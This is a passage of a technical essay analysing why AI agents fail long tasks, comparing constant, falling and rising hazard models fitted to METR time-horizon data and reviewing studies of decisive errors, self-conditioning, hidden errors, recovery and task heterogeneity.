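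When we count subtasks, the 1% could be the chance of a slip on each subtask, or it could be the share of subtasks that the agent doesn't know how to do. Both give the same average curve, but they differ when the agent repeats a task. An agent that only makes slips will pass some runs and fail others on most tasks near its horizon, while an agent with gaps in its abilities will pass every run on some tasks and none on others. GPT-5's results are closer to the second pattern. If it only made slips, and all tasks of a given length were equally hard, it would pass eight runs out of eight on fewer than 3% of METR's tasks near its horizon. As mentioned earlier, it actually does so on a third of them. Some of the hazard must therefore come from lasting differences in which tasks GPT-5 can do, rather than from random errors.

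*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding of errors is a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It cites evidence that coding agents show signs of strain before they fail, which a process without memory would not produce. It also cites Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending-machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. Those failed runs are compatible with a single fatal event, but they don't show that such events are equally likely throughout a run.

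### Looking for the fatal error in failed runs

Success curves are indirect evidence about errors. Other researchers look for the errors themselves, usually for one decisive step in each failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they take the earliest.

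A decisive error is not the same as a fatal error. If a run fails only because two errors both occurred, correcting either one would rescue it, so both errors are decisive and neither is fatal. If a run contains two fatal errors, correcting one leaves the other in place, so the run has no decisive error.

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built small examples of both situations by corrupting messages between four agents doing arithmetic. In eight of their 24 cases, either of two corrupted messages was enough to make the answer wrong, so restoring one message at a time never corrected it.

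The share of failures that one correction can rescue is weak evidence about n, the number of errors it takes to make a run fail. Under the model in the previous section, removing one error from each failed run at the 50% horizon would rescue 69% of those runs if n = 1 and 53% if n = 2, assuming the rest of the run stays the same.

Most studies identify the decisive step by reading a transcript of what the agent did. Three experts labelled 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues and were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations. They had to choose one step per run, so the labels can't show whether a run had only one decisive step. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of these cases and found the label doubtful in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step.

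Experts agree even less when they can choose several steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16%, and 56% were marked by only one.

Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement on 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. However, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels before two people reviewed them, and starting from the same draft may have made the reviewers agree more. The median run had 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7, after which the agent typically had one more step in which it could still have recovered.

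This is probably the best evidence from transcripts that one early mistake can make a run fail. It fits a constant hazard less well. About 34% of all the runs passed. At that pass rate, if a fatal error were equally likely at every step of a 27-step run, the median fatal error would come at about step 10. This calculation is rough because it treats all the tasks as equally hard.

Correcting a step and rerunning the agent from there gives more convincing evidence. Ma and colleagues did this in *DoVer* by editing plans and messages, and rescued 18–28% of failed attempts at general assistant tasks and 49% at maths problems. But an agent may succeed the second time without any help. *MASIF* (2026) reports that replaying failed runs with no correction rescued 42% in one system working on problems from the same maths collection, so much of the 49% could be luck. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) add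 in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that studies such as *DoVer* do not report how faithfully they restore the original state.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) checked the restored state and included a control that replayed the agent's original action. The study collected 62 runs that an agent reliably failed in a simulated back office for an online shop. Thirteen models each read every run and chose one action to replace, and the agent then continued on its own five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control (95% interval 40 to 63).

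So a single correction often rescues a run, but it may work at more than one step. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, and correcting either step can work. The first mistake leads to the second, but a replay alone couldn't distinguish this from a failure that needed two separate errors. Five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model, and these may have contained several independent mistakes.

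To show that one error is enough (n = 1), researchers need to add a single error to a successful run and see it fail, or show that nothing could have saved the run after the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures, each produced by inserting one error into a successful run. These failures show that a single error can be fatal in many kinds of task. But the collection includes only the insertions that caused failure, so it doesn't show how often an agent survives one.

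In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) took the second approach with τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customer requests and succeed if the final database is correct. For each failure, they looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. Most of the other failed runs ended when the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still within reach. Giving up ends a run by itself, so it could count as a fatal error, but an agent might give up after one mistake or after a series of small difficulties.

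The share of failures with such a point of no return varied widely. For the same small Llama model, it was 36% on airline requests and 2% on retail requests. It was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom requests in a newer version of the benchmark, and 8% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A coding agent can usually undo a bad edit, but a customer-service agent often can't take back a refund or a cancellation. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so probably few errors in them are fatal in this strict sense. If one error is enough to make an agent fail these tasks, it's more likely because the agent doesn't notice the error or can't work out how to fix it.

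## The case that hazard falls as a task goes on

Ord had said that someone should compare the curves formally. Hamilton (2026) published such an analysis in January 2026, using Weibull curves fitted to METR's results. A Weibull curve with κ = 1 is an exponential curve, which has a constant hazard. The fitted κ was below 1 for every model and for people, which means the hazard falls as task length increases.

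### The fitted values

κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hazard when length doubles | none | −7% | −24% | −35% |
| Success at 15 minutes | 84% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| Success at 4 hours | 6% | 9% | 20% | 31% |
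| Success at 16 hours | almost 0% | 0.02% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 17 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The last figure in the table is absurd, since even METR's shortest tasks take a person one second. A Weibull curve that fits human performance reasonably well on tasks of about an hour can't be trusted on very easy ones.

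For a single model, the hazard can look close to constant. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons correspond to a κ of about 0.83.

Hamilton found that the Weibull scale parameter, which raises or lowers the hazard at all task lengths together, improves greatly in larger and more capable models, but found no correlation between model size and κ. These models fail less often at every length, but their hazard doesn't fall more steeply. Hamilton warned against relying heavily on this result, because the two parameters are correlated and the weakest models fail so early that the data poorly constrain their curves.

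The κ values may show no trend because most of the apparent differences in slope between models are probably noise. In a later test, from March 2026, METR fitted several kinds of curve to its data, each time leaving out one family of similar tasks and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best.

### Whether people recover better

Hamilton compares the falling hazard to infant mortality, in which the risk of death is high at first and much lower for those who survive. On this reading, an agent that gets through the start of a task will probably finish it. People show the pattern more strongly, and Hamilton suggests that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes will rarely fail later. When Hamilton added METR's newer data on 3 February, the scale parameters of GPT-5 and Claude Opus were similar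 to the human one, but κ was still lower for people, which Hamilton took as a sign that people are better at correcting errors.

"Rarely" is too strong for tasks near the horizon. Suppose a person with κ = 0.37 and an agent with κ = 0.6 each complete half of 90-minute tasks. The person has a 79% chance of getting through the first five minutes and, after that, a 63% chance of finishing. For the agent, the chances are 88% and 57%. After a good start, the person is more likely to finish than the agent, but still fails more than a third of the time.

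A lower κ isn't direct evidence of better error correction, because repairing a fixed share of errors leaves the hazard constant. The hazard would fall if the agent got better at repairing errors during the run, or made fewer of them as it went on. A lower κ also isn't direct evidence that a person understands the task, because they may understand it, or not, from the first minute.

The human results also pool people of different ability, which lowers κ, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 could therefore exist even if people and agents worked through tasks the same way.

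### Peto's paradox

Hamilton introduced the analysis with a puzzle from cancer research. If cancer needs several changes in one cell, animals with more cells and longer lives should get far more of it. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives the predicted risk as proportional to body size multiplied by the sixth power of lifespan. The epidemiologist Richard Peto wondered why the prediction fails for mice and people. Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) explain in *Peto's Paradox* that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but the two species don't differ enormously in their chance of developing cancer. Lynch's formula would make the human risk about 700 billion times greater.

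The usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals evolved better defences against cancer. Hamilton likens model size to body mass and task length to lifespan, and asks whether larger models have a "Peto-like" robustness that grows the longer they operate.

The comparison supports a falling hazard less well than it first seems to, because Peto's paradox concerns differences between species. Within a species, cancer still becomes more common with age, as Lynch notes, so even an elephant's good defences don't make its own risk fall as it gets older. *Size, longevity and cancer* (Wensink, 2016) analyses a version of the multistage model in which the number of cells multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age, while the number of required changes alters the shape of the hazard curve. The closest counterpart of an elephant's defences is therefore an AI model's scale parameter, which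 does improve with model size, rather than κ.

The paradox is also less puzzling for agents, because a larger AI model still produces one run at a time, whereas a larger body has more cells that can turn cancerous. The multistage model therefore gives no reason to expect larger AI models to fail more often. Wensink considers the original paradox circular anyway, because animals can be large and long-lived only if they resist cancer well. The same reasoning applies to agents, which have long horizons because their hazard is low.

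Biologists still disagree about whether the paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* that larger species get more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto had predicted only that risk should scale with the number of cells, not that size and cancer would be unrelated. Lynch concludes that large species get more cancer than small ones but less than their size would suggest.

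### Why Ord accepted the result

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been convincing, because a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and can always fit at least as well as an exponential one.

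This agreement is limited evidence because the models all attempted tasks from the same collection, with the same human times attached. Anything about those tasks that lowers κ will tend to lower it for every model, and for people too. Finding κ below 1 in many models makes it unlikely that the result is a fluke of one model's runs, but it doesn't establish whether the cause lies in the agents or in the tasks.

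Ord concluded that agents should do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. For a given 50% horizon, a low κ is neither good nor bad overall, because it helps on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach.

Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its published horizons, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, would correspond to a κ of about 0.48. But in Hamilton's fit, its κ was similar to other agents' and its scale parameter was similar to people's. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that there might be too little data on any individual model.

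Some of the gap that puzzled Ord may have come from a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which METR corrected a month later, in March. The procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. That part of the gap need not appear in Hamilton's separate fit.

### A κ of 0.6 as a number of errors

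In the Weibull version of Armitage and Doll's model, κ equals the number of required errors, n. A κ of 0.6 would mean that a run fails after 0.6 errors, which is meaningless because a failure takes at least one. The bias that makes a Weibull fit understate n can't explain a κ of 0.6, because it never takes κ below 1.

At least one assumption of the simple model, such as a constant error rate or equal difficulty among tasks of the same length, must therefore be wrong for these data. Armitage and Doll faced a similar problem with lung cancer, and kept the number of changes but let their rates vary. The same is possible here. If opportunities for error grew only with the 0.3 power of human time, a failure that needed two errors would give a κ of 0.6 when errors are rare, so a κ below 1 doesn't show that one error is enough.

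One possible explanation is that agents really become less likely to fail as a run proceeds. An agent might learn its way around a codebase, for example, or write tests early that catch its later mistakes. The hardest decision might also come at the start, leaving only routine work once the agent has a workable plan.

The other main candidate explanation is that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task but much higher in some tasks than in others of the same length. Once tasks are long enough for the agent to fail nearly all the hard ones, making them longer reduces its successes only on the easy ones, and only slowly. The hazard then seems to fall, although it doesn't fall within any task. Zhao proves that a mixture can produce a κ below 1 even if the hazard within each task is rising. Both explanations could be true at once, but they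 have different implications for restarting an agent that has been working for a long time.

Longer tasks in METR's collection also tend to be harder, and Hamilton writes of "task time/difficulty" because the data can't separate the two. The value of κ will be too high to describe what happens within a task if long tasks are harder per hour than short ones, and too low if they contain more routine work.

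### How measurement can lower κ

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be easy, and a few such failures can flatten the whole fitted curve. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic slope β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The test overstates the effect, because no agent is perfect on short tasks, but it shows how much of the shallow slope came from failures on those tasks.

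If an agent has a small chance of failing any task, whatever its length, a survival model represents that chance as a burst of hazard at the very beginning. This would count as a falling hazard, but it would be little evidence of whether an agent has a lower hazard in its fifth hour than in its second.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve as well, because they group together tasks whose true lengths differ. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise of the same kind, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. For the Weibull fit to Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 39% and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, which would take κ from about 0.5 to about 0.66, closer to 1 but still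 below it. METR considers the adjustment very uncertain.

### Weibull or log-logistic

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely a curve fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalty was the same. The Weibull curve scored better for seven language models and the log-logistic curve for another seven. A combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic curve. METR also found little difference between the two when it tested them on left-out task families.

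For some models, the choice of curve determines whether the hazard rises at first. In Zhao's log-logistic fits to METR's first data release, GPT-5 has a β of 1.11, so its hazard rises until about a seventh of the 50% horizon and then falls. A Weibull curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons has a κ of about 0.9, so its hazard falls from the start. Because a Weibull hazard can't change direction, a fitted κ below 1 doesn't rule out an early rise.

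The two curves differ most on very short and very long tasks. On very short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly (t/h)^β on the log-logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/h)^κ on the Weibull curve. When both are fitted to the same results, κ tends to be smaller than β, so the Weibull failure rate shrinks more slowly as tasks get shorter. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic curve, so an agent with a 99% horizon of 20 minutes on the log-logistic curve would have a 99% horizon of one minute on the Weibull curve.

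Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and Hamilton finds it the more natural account of how agents fail. The data don't support their preference. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. Hamilton thinks telling the curves apart at very high reliability could require more than 10,000 tasks, ideally independent ones. Even then, the results might not show what happens on long tasks, since short tasks may be a different kind of work.

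## The case that errors accumulate before a run fails

A success curve can't show individual errors, but researchers can look for them inside runs. Several who have done so conclude that errors build up, and that an agent that makes one and carries on is then more likely to fail. This would make the hazard rise during a run, whereas the fits in the previous section show it falling with task length. Both could be true, because the fits compare different tasks.

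A rising hazard would not prove that failure takes several errors, though, because Armitage and Doll's process is only one of at least four mechanisms that can produce it.

### Four ways for the hazard to rise

- Failure may take several independent errors, as in Armitage and Doll's model.
- One error may make the next more frequent. An agent that misreads a specification may write the wrong code and then test it against the wrong requirement. As time passes, more of the surviving runs contain a first error, so the hazard rises.
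- A fatal error may stay hidden. The run can no longer succeed, but nobody can tell until, say, a test fails 20 steps later.
- A growing context may cause errors by itself. The context is the text that a model reads before each step, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. Models can become less accurate as this text gets longer, even if it contains no mistakes.

| | Required errors (n) | Rate of new errors during a run | Can it change a success curve? |
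|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent errors | 2 or more | Constant | Yes |
| Errors that cause errors | Varies | Rises after an error | Yes, if runs can survive the first error |
| A hidden fatal error | 1 | Constant | No |
| A growing context | 1 | Rises even without an error | Yes |

A hidden error can't change METR's success curves because METR scores only the final result. Such an error makes the hazard seem to rise only if researchers date the failure from its first visible sign.

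Hidden errors and growing contexts can both produce hazard curves close to the multistage model's, even when a single error is enough to cause each failure. Suppose the time until a fatal error and the time it then stays hidden are each exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. The time until the failure shows is the sum of the two, which follows exactly the curve for two required errors. If a growing context instead makes the rate of fatal errors rise in proportion to elapsed time, the result is a Weibull curve with κ = 2.

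### Planting errors in a model's history

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a longer context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needs no planning. A dictionary in the prompt assigns each word a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

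All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of 1% would have left 86% of runs free of mistakes at that point. Some of this decline may only reflect an unusually easy first turn, when the total starts at zero and the model has no real addition to do.

Sinha and colleagues then wrote the model's earlier answers, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But both large and small models became less accurate when the history contained more wrong answers. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because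 models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers set the error rate and compared histories with the same number of turns. Harder tasks and longer contexts therefore can't explain the difference.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for current agents. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the context helped models that didn't reason first. But an agent's errors may also change files or databases, and ignoring old text won't undo those changes.

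Self-conditioning also can't explain why so few runs of the adding task were free of mistakes, because a run stops being free of mistakes at its first one, when the model has no earlier error of its own to react to. Self-conditioning can affect whether an agent passes a task only if the agent can still pass after its first error.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, since they are based on finding agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which an agent might also do because the task is too hard for it.

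Agents sometimes recover from planted errors. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced hardware faults into the models running agents. When a fault led to a malformed tool call, the agent still completed the task in 3.3–25.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some agents noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, and others checked the call against the tool's specification. Whether an error is fatal can also depend on the benchmark's rules. When a fault made the model repeat one token until it reached its output limit, the benchmark ended the run, so no agent recovered.

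### Errors that follow errors in ordinary runs

Toolathlon, the tool-use test mentioned earlier, allows a comparison that holds difficulty fixed. Each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) focuses on the 515 model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure. These made up 22.5% of the combinations, so the results may not apply to tasks that a model always passes or always fails.

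For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A call to any other tool counts as off course. After an off-course call, the chance that the next call was also off course was 22.7 percentage points above the 18.1% baseline (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2). The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compares calls within the same run, so it can't simply reflect some runs having more off-course calls than others.

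Lee concludes that deviations reinforce themselves. But the off-course calls weren't chosen at random, and using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that uses an unusual search tool to go through five pages of results makes five off-course calls in a row, even if the search works well.

The effect also fades quickly if it depends only on the previous call. An off-course call would raise the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, about 5 points at the one after that, and about 1 point at the third. Errors would then cluster, but they wouldn't keep building up over a run of 20 or more calls.

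Lee's evidence on timing fits gradual accumulation better. Successful and failed runs were about equally close to the usual set of tools after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run. A difference appeared at 75% (p = 0.043) and was clear by the end. Lee takes this as evidence against a single early mistake, but the measure records only the names of tools. If an agent opens the right file but misunderstands it, the measure won't show a difference until the agent starts using different tools.

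Even Lee's example could be a case of a fatal error. The same model tried twice to create a GitHub milestone and made identical choices for the first five steps. In the failed run, it then fetched a web page in the wrong format, made 32 more off-course calls and never wrote the required file.

*SWE-agent* (2024) reported that a GPT-4 coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed attempt. The agent attempted 2,294 real software issues, and in 51.7% of its runs at least one edit failed an automatic check for errors such as bad syntax.

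The chance of eventual success must fall somewhat after a first failure, because every edit that never succeeds begins with a failed attempt. If each attempt has the same 78% chance of success, and the agent gives up on the edit after 37% of its failures, the results match both published figures almost exactly, even though no failure makes the next attempt more likely to fail. Under these assumptions, the chance of eventual success would stay at 57% after a second or third failure. *SWE-agent* reports that the odds keep falling as failed edits accumulate. This could mean that failures cause further failures, or that repeated failures mostly happen on hard edits.

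The developers also ran the agent without the check, so faulty edits took effect. It solved 15% of 300 issues, compared with 18% with the check. We would expect a drop if uncorrected errors caused later ones, but the difference is only nine issues and could easily be chance.

### Errors that begin early and show late

The best evidence for hidden errors comes from the 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated. In the failed runs they marked not only the decisive error, at a median of step 7, but also the point after which the agent never got back on track (about step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). (The gaps between these medians don't describe a typical run, in which the agent had only one more step to recover. But a fifth of failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten.)

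In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23. If we date the failure from that message, the agent seems to have worked well for 22 steps, but it made the decisive error almost immediately.

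False assumptions like this one were the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%. Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of decisive errors as misuse of information the agent already had, and 32.8% as a lack of knowledge or skill.

Hidden errors are often discoverable before a run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzes 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A Claude model annotated the runs and no human checked a sample of its annotations, though every step it marked can be looked up in the original run.

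Errors also seem to become harder to fix with time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a test in which six agents that operate desktop software took over their own failed runs at different numbers of steps after the error. Without hints, they noticed the error in only 20–38% of cases, after an average of 9 to 42 steps depending on the model. When they took over 25 steps after the error, none recovered. A mistake that is easy to fix at first may therefore become fatal if it goes unnoticed, even without a second mistake.

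### Evidence that separate errors combine

None of these findings shows that failure takes several independent errors, which is what Armitage and Doll's model requires. The most direct evidence so far is in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where 34 of the 95 failed runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. In eight of those 34, the second fault was in the software around the agent.

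But second faults are also common when one error is enough to make a run fail. If fatal errors arrive at a constant rate and the agent keeps working after the first, 31% of failed runs at the 50% horizon contain at least two. The observed share is 36%, or 27% excluding the eight software faults. The comparison is rough, because the tasks weren't chosen to be at the agents' horizons, but it shows that you can't tell from the count whether two errors were each sufficient or both required.

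Sorting failures by type doesn't distinguish them either. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, use seven categories of failure, including "history error accumulation", meaning mistakes that compound across steps. The other six cover the environment, instructions, false assumptions, planning, memory limits and forgotten constraints. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks.

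A language model then labelled the failures. On a pilot set of 40 runs, its labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.61 between human annotators. Wang and colleagues allow several categories for one run, so the same run can be labelled as forgetting a constraint, making a false assumption and accumulating errors. The labels don't show whether any one of these would have been enough to make the run fail. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer, and memory failures may result more from a growing context than from earlier mistakes.

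### Errors that enter, recover or become failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, also contains a simple model of how errors turn into failures. A run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Three probabilities control what happens at each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r;
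- a contaminated run fails with probability b, and failure is permanent.

A clean run must become contaminated before it can fail. For illustration, the study sets q to 3% and b to 5%, and compares an agent that never recovers with one that has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. Survival at step 100 is about 0.1 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. The table is calculated from the same probabilities.

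| | No recovery (r = 0) | Recovery (r = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminations that end in failure | 100% | 17% |
| Runs that have not failed after 100 steps | 11% | 64% |
| Clean runs after 100 steps | 5% | 58% |
| Hazard after 1 step | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Hazard after 10 steps | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| Hazard after 100 steps | 2.8% | 0.46% |

Recovery has such a large effect because a contaminated run must eventually either recover or fail. The chance that it fails first is b/(r + b). Without recovery this is 100%, so every error ends in failure if the run lasts long enough. With r at 25%, it is 5/30, and five errors in six do no lasting harm. Once recovery is common, the hazard settles at roughly the rate at which errors enter, multiplied by the chance that each one ends in failure:

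hazard ≈ q × b / (r + b)

This gives 0.5% per step for the agent that recovers. The exact rate is slightly lower, at 0.46%, because a contaminated run can't become contaminated again until it recovers.

The study concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. This is true for an agent that rarely recovers, but much less so for one that already recovers well. Starting from r = 25%, doubling r would raise survival at step 100 from 64% to 77%, while halving either q or b would raise it to 79%. For such an agent, preventing errors or making them less harmful is at least as useful as recovering from more of them.

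At least some agents rarely recover from their errors. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tests of tool use. A stronger model judged that 84% of the runs contained an error and that the agent later recovered from only 19% of the erroneous steps. If 19% of contaminations ended in recovery, r would be about 1.2% per step, and survival at step 100 would be 17%, only slightly higher than with no recovery. A stronger agent would probably recover more often.

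The model leaves out several things that the evidence suggests are important. It has no self-conditioning, since a contaminated run can't pick up further errors. It also keeps r constant, whereas the desktop agents in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* recovered less often when they took over later. Recovery also doesn't always depend on noticing the error, although the study calls r "detection-driven". In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), an agent recovered from redundant browsing just by continuing with the task.

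Even so, the model shows that recovery changes the shape of the hazard as well as its level. Without recovery, the model is a two-stage version of Armitage and Doll's process, in which an error occurs and a later event turns it into failure. In that case, the hazard is still rising after 50 steps. With r at 25%, the hazard is almost flat after ten steps and the success curve is close to exponential, as in the earlier example of an agent that corrects each error after about three minutes.

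## Whether differences between tasks produce the shape

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, errors could build up within runs even though success curves imply a falling hazard. The curves alone can't show whether this is happening, but repeated runs of the same tasks give some evidence.

### How pooling lowers the hazard

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. Each hour it fails 10% of the easy tasks still in progress and 50% of the hard ones, so the hazard is constant within each group.

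| | Easy tasks in progress | Hard tasks in progress | Failures | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Hour 2 | 900 | 500 | 340 | 24% |
| Hour 3 | 810 | 250 | 206 | 19% |

Hard tasks make up half of the work in progress in the first hour but less than a quarter in the third, so the pooled hazard drops. By the tenth hour almost no hard tasks are left, and the pooled hazard is just above the easy tasks' 10%.

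METR can't observe hard tasks dropping out like this, but comparing tasks of different lengths gives the same numbers. If half the tasks at every length are hard, this agent passes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Reading those rates as a survival curve gives the falling hazard in the table.

Survival analysts call the hidden difference between the groups frailty. Frailty multiplies the hazard, so at every moment a task with a frailty of 2 has twice the hazard of a task with a frailty of 1.

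Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of convicts released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate would decline if each person gradually reformed, but it would also decline if some had reformed on release, others were incorrigible, and nobody's risk ever changed. In another example, the hazard rises steadily for 95% of a population and the other 5% are immune. The pooled hazard rises and then falls, although no individual's hazard ever falls. They suggest that this may be why divorce rates rise and then fall. For an agent, the immune group would be tasks that it always passes.

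The conclusion by Ord that hazard rates decline "as the task goes on" therefore needs more support than a κ below 1.

### What a success curve leaves open

Zhao worked out exactly how little a success curve reveals about the hazard within tasks. Any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The case of β = 1 is easy to check. Suppose the hazard λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The success rate at length t is then the average of e^(−λt) over all the tasks:

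S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's formula with β = 1, which is close to the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The formula doesn't require extreme differences between tasks. Among tasks at the 50% horizon, the agent would succeed at least 75% of the time on the easiest quarter and at most 25% on the hardest quarter.

The same is true of any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53. Fits to real agents mostly give κ between 0.6 and 0.9, so a mixture of constant hazards can make the overall hazard fall as steeply as theirs does.

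A falling curve can even come from tasks in which the hazard rises. In Zhao's frailty model, the chance of passing a task is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's frailty and k is the within-task shape. Like κ, k is above 1 for a rising hazard and below 1 for a falling one, but it describes what happens within a single task. (It isn't the number of required errors.) Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β fits this model for every k of at least β, and for no smaller k. For a Weibull curve, the lower limit is κ.

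A κ of 0.6 therefore means that k is at least 0.6, with no upper limit. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, k would be 0.6. The more they differ, the higher k must be to produce the same curve. For a log-logistic curve, any k above β strictly requires a frailty distribution with an infinite mean, because there must always be some tasks far harder than the rest. No collection of 228 tasks can match that exactly, but METR's includes tasks that an agent always fails and others of similar length that it always passes.

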